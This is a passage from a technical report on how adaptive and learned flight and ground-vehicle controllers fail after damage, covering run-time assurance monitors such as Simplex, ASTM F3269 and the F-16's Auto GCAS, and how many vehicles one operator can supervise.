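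The pilot's errors matter most in explaining the spin, though he made them without reliable controls and under an extremely heavy workload. The MH-96 was more responsible for what happened next, because the aircraft had already stopped spinning when the oscillation began. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the system. That criticism is fair, but it is poor design to rely on a pilot remembering a switch at such a moment.

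According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo. These measures might help prevent another spin, but they would not have stopped the gain from rising.

### Fast dynamics that the model leaves out

The proof for model reference adaptive control, given earlier, assumed that nothing outside the model affects the motion. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much depends on that assumption. Their best-known example starts from a very simple model of a plant:

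y′ = −y + 2u

Here y is the motion and u is the order. The designers want the motion to follow

yₘ′ = −3yₘ + 3r

and the control law u = −y + 1.5r achieves this exactly. But in the real plant, each order first passes through a fast lag. If w is the order as it comes out of the lag, the full equations are

w″ + 30w′ + 229w = 229u

y′ = −y + 2w

The lag settles about 15 times faster than the motion, so most engineers would leave it out of the model.

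The model stays stable however strong the feedback is, but the real plant becomes unstable when the feedback gain exceeds about 17. The ideal gain is 1, so the margin looks very comfortable.

The controller fails when the command also includes a rapid oscillation at 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second. At that frequency, the real plant lags by half a cycle, so it moves in the opposite direction to the command. The reference model doesn't, and no setting of the two gains can remove the mismatch. The update law keeps changing the gains anyway. Averaged over a cycle, the product of the error and the reading always has the sign that strengthens the feedback, so the gain rises past 17 and the plant becomes unstable.

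Rohrs and colleagues trace the problem to two "infinite-gain operators" in the equations, which mean that a signal of limited size can push the adaptive gains up without limit. An oscillating disturbance in the plant's output can also do this, and it does not need a special frequency. The Lyapunov proof is correct, but it applies only to the plant described by its equations.

When a journal published the paper in 1985, an editor noted that it had already provoked years of discussion among adaptive control researchers, and added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading figure in the field. In practice, the warning sign is a gain that climbs steadily for no apparent reason, followed by rapid oscillation in the actuators. By the time the oscillation is visible in the vehicle's motion, there may be only seconds left to respond.

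### Drift during steady motion

Gains can also drift when a vehicle does nothing demanding. The damaged vehicle in the earlier example has b = 0.5 and correct gains of −6 and 4. When it holds a steady command of 0.2, its sensor reading x contains rapid noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The reference model is steady, so the same noise appears in the error e. The update law multiplies x by e, so the product includes the square of the noise, which is never negative and can't average out to zero.

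As a result, the feedback gain kₓ drifts slowly down. The command gain kᵣ rises to compensate, which keeps the vehicle almost exactly on its command and halves the drift. With an adaptation speed γ of 10, kₓ falls by about 7 an hour. If orders take 0.2 seconds to act, this vehicle becomes unstable when kₓ falls below about −14, after roughly 70 minutes. For most of that time the average tracking error is only about 0.001, so an operator watching only the error would see nothing wrong.

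The gains drift because a steady command does not provide persistent excitation, so nothing corrects them when noise moves them. The MH-96 had a similar weakness. NASA reported brief periods of shaking when the aircraft moved again after the controller's gain had drifted up.

### Dead zones, limits and filters

One remedy for drift is a dead zone like the one on NASA's NF-15B. In the drift example, a dead zone of 0.06 would cover three standard deviations of noise and remove nearly all the drift. However, the software would also stop correcting real errors of that size, as happened with the NF-15B's roll network.

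Designers can also limit the gains themselves. With the same delay of 0.2 seconds, the healthy vehicle becomes unstable when kₓ falls below about −7.2. A limit of −7 keeps it stable and still allows full correction when damage removes up to 57% of the actuator's effectiveness. Worse damage requires a gain that would be dangerous on a healthy vehicle, so designers have to decide how far to trust the software to distinguish a damaged vehicle from a healthy one.

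A vehicle that is stable at every fixed gain within the limits may still be unstable while the gains are changing. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues address this in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* with projection, a rule that smoothly stops a gain at its limit. While a gain sits at its limit, the controller behaves like a conventional linear one, and engineers can analyse it with standard methods. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* states that practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems had remained an open problem since the early 1980s, and offers a similar solution. Both results are for linear plants that don't change over time and whose full state the sensors can measure. Sudden damage breaks the condition that the plant doesn't change, at least at the moment it happens.

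The third common remedy is to filter signals before they reach the actuators or the adaptation. L1 control filters the signals going to the actuators. In a flight test based on Rohrs and colleagues' example, a small unmanned aircraft with artificially added fast dynamics remained stable under an L1 controller.

Filters also add delay. Before the X-15 flew with the MH-96, engineers found that its high gains would make the tail structure resonate, so they added a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. The filter's delay then caused oscillations at lower frequencies. The engineers reached an acceptable compromise only after reducing both the highest and the lowest gain the system could use. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence from the complete controller, including its filters, since a filter that prevents oscillation at one frequency can cause it at another.

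### Adapting against an actuator at its limit

When an actuator has reached its limit, stronger orders have no effect, but the error remains and the update law keeps adjusting the controller in response. Suppose a ground robot's drive delivers only 30% of the speed the software orders, and the software can order at most two metres per second. If the operator commands one metre per second, the robot can reach only 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4.

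If the controller multiplies the command by a gain and raises the gain by 0.4 every second, the gain goes from 2 to 10 in the 20 seconds after the robot reaches the limit. The operator then lowers the command to 0.2 metres per second. The controller multiplies this by 10 and still outputs a full-speed command, so the robot doesn't slow down. Because the update law also multiplies the error by the command, which is now small, the gain falls much more slowly than it rose. Half of the excess remains after about a minute.

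An engineer can see this failure in the recordings before it becomes dangerous, because the command stays flat at its maximum while the gain keeps changing. An actuator that can't move fast enough leaves a different trace, which on the X-15 was a sawtooth in the record of the control movements. NASA describes two flights on which the pitch axis used all the available control and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. One incident began with a fairly modest pitch command when the gain was far too high.

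The usual remedy is to stop adapting whenever an actuator reaches its limit, or to apply the same limits to the reference model so that its output stays within what the vehicle can achieve. NASA's engineers also restricted the hydraulic flow to the servos, which relayed electronic commands to the main actuators, so that the servos couldn't move so far ahead of the control surfaces. This largely stopped the pilot's controls from shaking in the simulator, but large commands could still saturate the system in flight.

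### A bad sensor that looks like damage

An adaptive controller sees the vehicle only through its sensors. In the running example, suppose the vehicle is healthy but its sensor starts to report half of every deviation. If the reading is z = 0.5x, then

z′ = z + 0.5u

The same equation describes a vehicle whose actuator has lost half its effectiveness. No adaptation method can distinguish the two cases using only this sensor and the commands, however much data it collects.

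The adaptive controller changes its gains to −6 and 4. The reading then follows the command perfectly, but the vehicle itself goes twice as far as commanded. A command of 0.5 would take it to a deviation of 1, the edge of its recoverable set.

The original fixed control law would do worse here, because the vehicle would settle at four times the commanded value. But the sensor would read twice the commanded value, which is an obvious error. Adaptation brings the visible error to zero, which makes the fault harder for a remote operator to notice, as it can with damage.

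The vehicle needs another source of information to tell the two cases apart. A different kind of instrument is often better than a spare of the same kind, because icing or electrical noise may affect identical sensors at the same time. For example, satellite navigation could show that the vehicle is turning more sharply than its motion sensors report. While the sources disagree, the safest choice is usually to stop adapting and keep the last gains that worked.

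Controllers that don't adapt are also vulnerable to bad data, so removing adaptation would not eliminate this risk. In January 1995 an X-31, a US-German research aircraft whose control laws depended on airspeed, crashed after its airspeed data went wrong. Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012) write in *Breaking the mishap chain* that safety analysts had relied too much on automatic systems to alert the pilot to such errors, and that important information did not reach the pilot in time. An adaptive system that works without airspeed data, as the MH-96 did, avoids one form of this risk.

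### A frozen policy outside its training

A frozen policy can't drift, but it can meet a fault that its training didn't include. Earlier, a compromise control law with gains of −4 and 2.4 kept the example vehicle stable for any effectiveness b between 0.5 and 1. If b falls to 0.25, the equation becomes

x′ = 0.6r

The vehicle no longer corrects deviations. A steady command of 0.1 makes it drift by 0.06 every second, and after about four seconds it leaves its recoverable set. The designers would see no sign of this in results from inside the training range.

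MAVEN's comparison with a basic quadrotor policy and Marquis and Farhood's test with a fluttering rudder, the 2025 and 2026 simulations described earlier, both support this concern. Wider training is clearly worthwhile, but the average success rate can hide the cases that matter most to the buyer.

Policies with a memory, such as Kim and colleagues', summarise the drone's recent motion in a short code. An unfamiliar fault may produce much the same code as a familiar one that needs a different response, and so lead the policy to respond wrongly. The weights are frozen, so engineers who inspect them afterwards will find no damage.

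A growing residual, the gap between predicted and measured motion, is a better sign of failure. Engineers can set a threshold for the residual above which a simpler controller takes over, but they have to choose it before they know which fault will occur. A cap on the policy's contribution, like the one Kim and colleagues use, limits the harm from a bad decision, but it also limits how much the policy can help after severe damage.

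### Two controllers that adapt to each other

Two vehicles that operate close together can form a feedback loop that neither has alone. Suppose two drones fly side by side and both correct the gap between them. Each drone's correction is proportional to the error, with a gain k, and takes effect after 0.2 seconds. If only one drone corrects the gap, the flight is stable for any k below about 7.9. If both correct it, their gains add. Two drones that have each adapted to a gain of 5 are therefore stable when each is tested beside a partner that holds its course. When they fly together, their combined gain is 10, and the gap oscillates more and more widely.

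Adaptation makes this harder to prevent because each controller adapts to the other vehicle's reactions as if they came from its own vehicle. When one controller changes its gains, the plant changes for the other, which then adapts again. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because it requires the plant to stay constant while the gains adapt.

When the adaptive controllers of two vehicles disturb each other, both vehicles oscillate at the same frequency and settle down when one stops adapting. Possible remedies are to let only one vehicle adapt at a time, to make one adapt much more slowly, or to set a shared limit on the two gains. The trials described in the previous section tested one adapting vehicle at a time, so there is little evidence of how well these remedies work in practice. The X-15 offers a partial parallel within one aircraft, where separate pitch and roll controllers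 competed for the same tail surfaces.

### Deliberate interference

An opponent may try to feed a vehicle false sensor signals or corrupt its controller's training data. For control, this is an extreme form of the sensor problem. The X-15's faulty experiment produced misleading signals by accident, and the adaptive system could not distinguish signals caused by a motor in the wingtip from those caused by the aircraft's motion.

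Adaptation can make a controller more vulnerable to false data because the effects may outlast the data. In the sensor example, the controller still has gains of −6 and 4 when the sensor recovers. The healthy vehicle then settles 20% short of its commands until the software adapts again, whereas a fixed control law would return to normal immediately. A controller with long-term memory could carry the effect into later missions. Corrupted training data can also endanger frozen controllers, and a fleet update would install the same fault in every vehicle unless pre-release tests caught it.

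Adaptation can sometimes help. A controller that can compensate for a lost sensor or an unexpected disturbance may also cope better with some interference, provided it still has a trustworthy source of information.

The best-tested defences were built for ordinary faults. The simulated schemes described earlier compare redundant air-data sensors and exclude a faulty one. Bomben and colleagues report that the NF-15B flew with limits on its network weights and a monitor that restricted rapid changes in the networks' commands. The monitor was meant to guard against a sudden failure of the experimental software or its computer. These results are useful evidence that such defences work against random faults, but a sensor check that catches one failed instrument may not catch several false readings that agree with one another.

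The basic defences for training data are to record where each set came from, restrict who can change it, and test every retrained controller on separate data that the training team can't alter. The flight and robot trials described earlier did not test any of these defences against an opponent. A military buyer would need an independent team to do so on the complete vehicle, with its normal sensors, limits and update process.

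## Limiting the controller while it operates

Engineers cannot list every way an adaptive controller might fail, so they add a simpler layer that limits the harm whichever failure occurs. This approach, called run-time assurance, uses a trusted monitor to check the vehicle as it moves and a trusted backup that takes over before the complex controller can push the vehicle past safe limits. The US Air Force has relied on a system of this kind in its F-16 fighters since 2014. Run-time assurance is harder when the vehicle is damaged, because the monitor and the backup normally depend on a model of the intact vehicle.

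### Taking control and giving it back

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. The primary controller, which may be a learned program or a person, issues an order. Before the order reaches the actuators, the monitor predicts where the order would take the vehicle. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the order passes through unchanged. If not, a switch sends the backup's order instead.

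This test is stricter than checking whether the vehicle is within its limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't avoid it. If the car is a distance d from the wall and can brake at a rate a, its highest safe speed is √(2ad). The monitor has to trigger before the car exceeds that speed.

The set of safe states depends on the backup controller as well as the hardware. In the earlier example, x′ = x + bu with orders between −1 and 1, full effort brings the healthy vehicle (b = 1) back from any deviation below 1. A backup that used only 60% of the actuator's range, perhaps to protect the airframe, could bring it back only from deviations below 0.6. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) therefore defines the recoverable set for a particular backup and length of time.

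Engineers can calculate this set before delivery and store its boundary. That makes the check fast, but for a complicated vehicle the calculation may be impossible or may give a set much smaller than the real one. Alternatively, the software can simulate the backup's manoeuvre a few seconds ahead in every control cycle. This works better for complicated vehicles but becomes less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs.

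The monitor also has to allow for its own reaction time. Suppose the backup takes over 0.1 seconds after the monitor triggers, and in the meantime a faulty primary controller pushes outward at full effort. A deviation of s then grows to

(s + 1)e^0.1 − 1

which stays below 1 only if s is below 0.81. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore reasonable for the healthy vehicle.

Designers need a separate rule for returning control to the primary controller. If a primary controller that is still faulty regains control as soon as the vehicle is back inside the threshold, it will push the vehicle out again. The two controllers then alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering, and this wears out actuators. A latched system returns control only after another condition is met, such as a deviation below 0.3, a fixed delay or an operator's approval. An adaptive primary controller should also stop adapting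 while the backup is in control, as it should when an actuator reaches its limit.

### Simplex and the ASTM standard

The best-known version of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which switches completely from a high-performance controller to a simple, verified one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary redundancy, in which three copies of a learned controller can all make the same mistake. A backup that works on different principles is less likely to share that mistake.

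Simplex suits software that changes itself. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes, because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup. This is a major advantage for online adaptation, where the control law may be different an hour after launch, but only while the vehicle still matches the model in the proof.

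The standards organisation ASTM set out requirements for such systems in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft, and one of its appendices deals with adaptive flight control by a neural network. It calls the untrusted controller the complex function and requires four trusted parts around it:

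- An input manager checks sensor data before the other parts use it.
- A safety monitor decides who should have control.
- A switch carries out that decision.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe.

The designer sets an outer bound that the aircraft must never cross and a threshold inside it that triggers the recovery function. After crossing the threshold, the aircraft may return to normal or stay safely under the recovery function's control for the rest of the flight. If it crosses the outer bound, the system has failed. The standard also rules out harmful jolts when control switches, a risk that led NASA's NF-15B team to limit the angle of the aircraft's frozen tail surface.

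Designers must also calculate the system's coverage:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function provably works, and each M is the set in which one monitor provably detects trouble. The aircraft is protected only in conditions where at least one recovery function and one monitor both apply. ASTM requires designers to keep the system within these conditions, and its standard does not cover operation outside them. Damage can take an aircraft outside them mid-flight. It can also cause the input manager to reject accurate sensor readings, because the input manager checks readings against known models of behaviour and a damaged aircraft may no longer behave as its model predicts.

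Under the standard, designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. Certifiers decide how much credit to give a monitor during airworthiness approval.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function allows a gentler intervention than a switch. Engineers choose a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a vehicle that moves according to x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, every order u must then satisfy

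∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that order. On the right, the function α is zero at the edge and grows with h. Under this condition, the vehicle can approach the edge, but only more and more slowly, and can never cross it. When the primary controller's order breaks the condition, the software replaces that order with the nearest one that satisfies it.

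For the example vehicle, take h = 0.8 − x, which keeps the deviation below 0.8, and let α double its input. The condition becomes

bu ≤ 1.6 − 3x

On the healthy vehicle, the largest order allowed falls from 0.4 at a deviation of 0.4 to −0.2 at 0.6 and −0.8 at 0.8. The correction builds up gradually, so there is no sudden handover. This takes more computation, because the software has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

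The condition protects the vehicle only if the actuator can carry out an order that satisfies it. At the edge, the vehicle in the example needs an order of −0.8/b. The actuator's limit is −1, so it can carry out this order when b is 1 (−0.8) but not when b is 0.5 (−1.6).

### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a clear example of run-time assurance in military service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began installing it in its Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s in September 2014. The software combines a terrain database with the aircraft's position and velocity to predict a collision (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the pull is always 5g, and the software takes over when the predicted recovery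 path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain.

In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex function. Licensed pilots can still lose consciousness or become disoriented. Auto GCAS therefore deals with losses that an adaptive control law can't address, those in which a working aircraft is given the wrong commands.

Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots would have switched off a system that interrupted them without need, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in which an F-16 with an unconscious student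 pilot fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, or roughly 1,400 feet every 1.5 seconds.

*Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives the highest published count for the F-16, crediting the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older total. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* repeats the figure of 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s. The system has been available for the F-35 since 2019. A photo report from Holloman Air Force Base, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), shows crews maintaining it on F-16s in May 2026.

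These counts don't include flight hours or false activations, so they don't give a rate. They are still better evidence of saved aircraft than any adaptive-control trial produced, because each one corresponds to a specific dive. The Air Force Safety Center confirmed to Popular Science that the system had saved two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada, taking over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

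The record provides little evidence about damaged aircraft, though. Auto GCAS is designed to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, and its rules keep it off if a subsystem it depends on has failed, the aircraft is too slow, or its angle of attack is too high. When a conscious pilot is aboard, leaving the recovery to the pilot is better than attempting an unreliable automatic one. An unmanned aircraft under the same rules would lose its protection with nobody aboard to take over.

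### When damage moves the boundary

Suppose damage halves b in the example. The recoverable set shrinks from deviations below 1 to those below 0.5, but the monitor still switches to the backup at 0.8. Although the backup then commands full effort, the deviation keeps growing, initially at 0.3 per second, and passes 1 about half a second later. On the healthy vehicle, the same command at 0.8 would have brought the deviation back to zero in 1.6 seconds.

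The monitor also gives no warning between 0.5 and 0.8. If the actuator is already at full effort when the deviation is 0.6, the vehicle takes another 1.1 seconds to reach the threshold, but it cannot be recovered at any point in that time. The barrier function has the same weakness if the software still uses b = 1, because it allows an outward order of 0.1 at a deviation of 0.5, where the damaged vehicle needs full effort inward.

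A backup designed for the intact vehicle can be dangerous even when the threshold is low. Suppose damage reduces b to 0.25 and the adaptive controller has correctly moved its gains to −12 and 8. A false alarm then replaces it with a backup whose original feedback gain of −3 is too weak to stabilise the damaged vehicle.

In this one-dimensional example, a backup that always pushes inward at full effort would avoid the problem, because that is the best response to a large deviation for any positive b. Only the monitor would then need the value of b. An aircraft has no single response that is always best, because damage can mix its axes. On the NF-15B, for example, a frozen tail surface turned pitch commands into roll.

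### Wider margins

The simplest solution is to switch earlier. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the highest safe threshold is 0.81b, so a vehicle that must survive a halving of b needs a threshold of about 0.4. That threshold also applies on every healthy flight, which halves the vehicle's usable range.

It also gets more false alarms. Suppose one independent gust a second pushes the healthy vehicle off course by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The deviation would exceed a threshold of 0.8 about once in four months of continuous operation, but a threshold of 0.4 about every two minutes, a rate the Auto GCAS designers would have rejected.

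A margin also covers only the damage its designers allowed for. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a margin preserves the safe set as long as the error in the applied order is no larger than the margin. With a larger error, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged set that extends past the original limit. In the example, losing half of b at full effort is an error of 0.5, and an enlarged set wouldn't help because no deviation beyond 0.5 is recoverable.

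Designers can restrict the vehicle less by adding margin only in the directions that need it. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) analyses plants of the same form as the example, with a separate equation for each direction of motion. The safe set has to shrink most in directions where the vehicle drifts strongly or its control is weak, and can stay the same size elsewhere. A drone with damaged roll control might therefore keep its normal limits in pitch, provided the damage hasn't coupled roll and pitch.

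### Updating the safe set after damage

If the software can estimate b, it can move the threshold as b changes. The values in the table are for the same reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an estimate of b accurate to within 0.1. The software uses the lowest value of b that the estimate allows.

| Threshold | Healthy (b = 1) | Half effectiveness (b = 0.5) | Quarter effectiveness (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
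| Fixed at 0.8 | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Fixed at 0.4 | In time, with half the range unused | In time | Too late |
| Updated from the estimate | In time, at 0.73 | In time, at 0.32 | In time, at 0.12 |

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in full. The software estimates the vehicle's unknown coefficients, with a guaranteed limit on the error of each estimate. It uses the estimates to predict the backup's path, then tightens the safety condition by the largest deviation that the remaining error could cause. As the estimates improve, the safety condition restricts the vehicle less.

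One test used a simulated quadrotor that was about 59% heavier than the weight in its model. When the filter relied on the original model, it intervened too late, and the drone sank below its minimum height. When the filter used the updated estimates, the drone stayed within all its limits. Extra weight reduces the acceleration that each unit of thrust produces, so its effect is close to that of a fall in b.

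The guarantee holds only if the coefficients are constant and lie within a range that the designers know in advance. Combat damage can change them suddenly. After an hour of normal flight, the error limits could have closed tightly around b = 1, and a sudden fall to 0.5 would put the true value outside them. The software would have to detect the damage and widen the limits again, which for a weak fault could take too long to save the vehicle.

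Daş and colleagues also acknowledge that sometimes no available order may satisfy the tightened conditions. The software then hands control to the backup, which must work for every value in the assumed range. Online estimation gives the vehicle more room to operate, but the designers still need a backup that can handle the worst damage on their list.

Sometimes the vehicle is already outside the safe set when the software detects the problem. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates this case. An adaptive controller with a margin for estimation error returned the system to the safe set in 0.53 seconds and kept it there. A controller without the margin took 0.71 seconds, and the system then left the set again and did not return. The example vehicle could not recover in this way once its deviation exceeded b.

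Aircraft researchers have looked for ways to reduce the calculation needed in flight. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026) cites earlier work that interpolates between safe flight limits stored in a database, and other work that trains a neural network to estimate the limits of an impaired aircraft. Both approaches depend on having prepared for similar damage. That is hard because faults can change an aircraft's aerodynamics and shift its centre of gravity in ways that are difficult to predict, according to *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026).

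*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a Simplex system that constructs its safe regions while a ground robot drives. The system kept a physical robot safe during tests with injected faults. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so computing time is not a serious obstacle for a slow robot. But the safe regions come from models that engineers identified at design time, so unfamiliar damage could still make the regions wrong.

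### Several backups

A vehicle can also carry several backup controllers that use different actuators. If an aircraft's ailerons jam, for example, a second backup could turn it with the rudder or uneven engine thrust. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a related variant, RSimplex, whose backup is a fault-tolerant controller.

Extra backups increase the coverage in ASTM's formula, but engineers have to verify each one, and the monitor has to choose the right one. If it can't diagnose the damage, it may have to try the backups in turn. Suppose b is 0.5, the threshold is a cautious 0.4, and the first backup has no effect. After 0.3 seconds the deviation has grown to 0.54, which is too late for a second backup that could have saved the vehicle if it had been tried first.

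Backups with different aims can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A modular system might avoid the ground first and leave the area while climbing. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes much more time and money to build. ASTM requires a priority order and suggests choosing the backup with the least risky outcome.

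### Stopping, landing or ending the flight

The last option is to abandon the mission and move the vehicle to a state that is safe almost regardless of the damage. For a ground robot, that usually means stopping, and once it has stopped on level ground it needs no controller. A robot that drives at one metre per second and brakes at two metres per second squared stops in 25 centimetres. If damage halves its braking, it stops in 50. An error in the model therefore adds some stopping distance, whereas the same error in an unstable aircraft can cause a crash.

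Stopping has its own risks in military use. A robot that halts on a steep slope may slide, and one that halts under fire is an easy target. A faster vehicle also needs more distance to stop. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres if it brakes at five metres per second squared, and 45 metres with half that braking.

A quadrotor can hover or land, but both require working motors. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling pattern as its safe state. The circle's radius is

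v² / (g tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 440 metres. If damage limits the bank to 15 degrees, it grows to about 950 metres, which could take the aircraft into a hillside or out of its permitted area. Circling also uses fuel and needs working controls the whole time, so the aircraft must eventually land, and a damaged one may not be able to reach a suitable site.

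Ending the flight, by cutting the engine or releasing a parachute, requires the least from a damaged aircraft. It can protect people on the ground if the monitor chooses the place well, but it usually means losing the aircraft, so it does not reduce the loss rate. A false alarm would cause the loss of a healthy aircraft, and in the hypothetical fleet used earlier, one false alarm every 95,000 hours would cancel all the benefit of self-repairing control. A false alarm that stops a ground robot usually wastes only a few minutes, so its designers can use a much more sensitive monitor.

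## Deciding how much human supervision is needed

A run-time monitor can act within a fraction of a second, but a person usually has to decide whether a damaged drone should continue its mission or whether a robot that has stopped under fire is worth rescuing. Whether learning control software lets that person supervise more vehicles depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long each problem takes to resolve, and what state a vehicle is in when the person takes over.

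### Steering, watching and authorising force

The operator of an armed vehicle may have three jobs. The first is steering, or controlling the vehicle's motion from moment to moment. The second is watching over it, which means noticing trouble, changing the route and deciding when to turn back. The third is authorising force, which means deciding whether the vehicle may use its weapon.

Adaptation directly affects steering and watching. The case for it is strongest in steering, because a remote operator is often too slow. With only a quarter of its actuator's effectiveness left, the example vehicle from earlier sections could become unrecoverable in as little as 0.9 seconds. If the video takes half a second to reach the operator and the command takes another half second to return, the command would arrive too late even if the operator reacted instantly.

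US policy on human judgement over the use of force applies no matter how the vehicle is steered, and adaptive control software doesn't speed up weapon decisions. Even a drone that flies itself well takes up a fifth of its operator's time if the operator has to make a two-minute weapon decision every ten minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The operator watched the drones' progress, changed their routes when something unexpected happened, and armed and fired their weapons. These three jobs compete for the operator's attention. In a real mission of this kind, software that handles damage could give the operator more time to check targets, but not if commanders use the time saved to add more drones.

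### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The usual estimate of vehicles per operator is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put things right. The estimate is

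fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can run alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. While it runs alone, the operator has time to attend to four others, so the fan-out is 5. The table shows how better control software might change the fan-out in this invented example.

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Vehicles if the operator is busy 70% of the time |
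|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 | 3.5 |
| Adaptive controller, equally easy interventions | 8 minutes | 1 minute | 9 | 6.3 |
| Adaptive controller, harder interventions | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Doubling the neglect time nearly doubles the fan-out if everything else stays the same. But software probably removes the easy interventions first, and if those that remain take 3 minutes each, the operator can supervise fewer vehicles than before.

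Removing easy interventions can't produce such a large fall by itself. Suppose the software removes half of all interventions, and that half took no time. The others must have averaged 2 minutes, so the fan-out is still 5, as with the ordinary controller. Fan-out drops below 5 only if the software also makes the remaining interventions longer than they used to be, for example because the operator first has to work out what the software has been doing.

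Fan-out also assumes that the operator is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and the last column of the table applies that limit.

They mainly criticize the formula for leaving out the time vehicles spend waiting for help. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so vehicles queue. If requests arrive at random in the five-vehicle example, there is a 63% chance that another vehicle will need help during any one-minute intervention. Real requests may also come in clusters, because a single ambush or sandstorm can damage several vehicles at once. A vehicle also waits until the operator notices that something is wrong, which can take seconds to minutes.

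Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In their simulation, this lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to notice problems. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. A 36% cut would reduce the fan-out of 5 to 3.2, which corresponds to an average wait of about 49 seconds. They present the corrected figure as an upper limit on how many drones a person could handle, not a prediction.

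Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the formula ignores false alarms. If each genuine request in the five-vehicle example came with one false alarm that also took a minute to check, the fan-out would fall to 3. Crandall (2009) considers neglect time and interaction time informative but insufficient by themselves.

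Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged weaknesses in their measure. Operators who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time even if the robot is working well. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, since it then takes longer to reach the next point where it needs help. This matters for the GVR-Bot, which drove through the chicane at about 40% of its usual speed with its software on. If the same slowdown stretched a neglect time of 4 minutes to 10, the fan-out would rise from 5 to 11, but 11 robots at 40% speed cover as much ground as 4.4 robots at full speed.

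Group commands can raise fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on robot swarms, points out that sending one command to several robots lowers the interaction time for each. This works best when the robots are alike. Robots with different damage have different limits, and an order that suits one may tip another over.

Because of these many influences, measurements of how many vehicles one operator can control vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes ways to measure this number for simulated robots, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that their results levelled off at about eight robots. A buyer can use the same method, adding vehicles until the team stops getting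 more done. Tests of adaptive software should include some damaged vehicles, because undamaged ones provide little information about how long the hard interventions take.

### Damage that the controller hides

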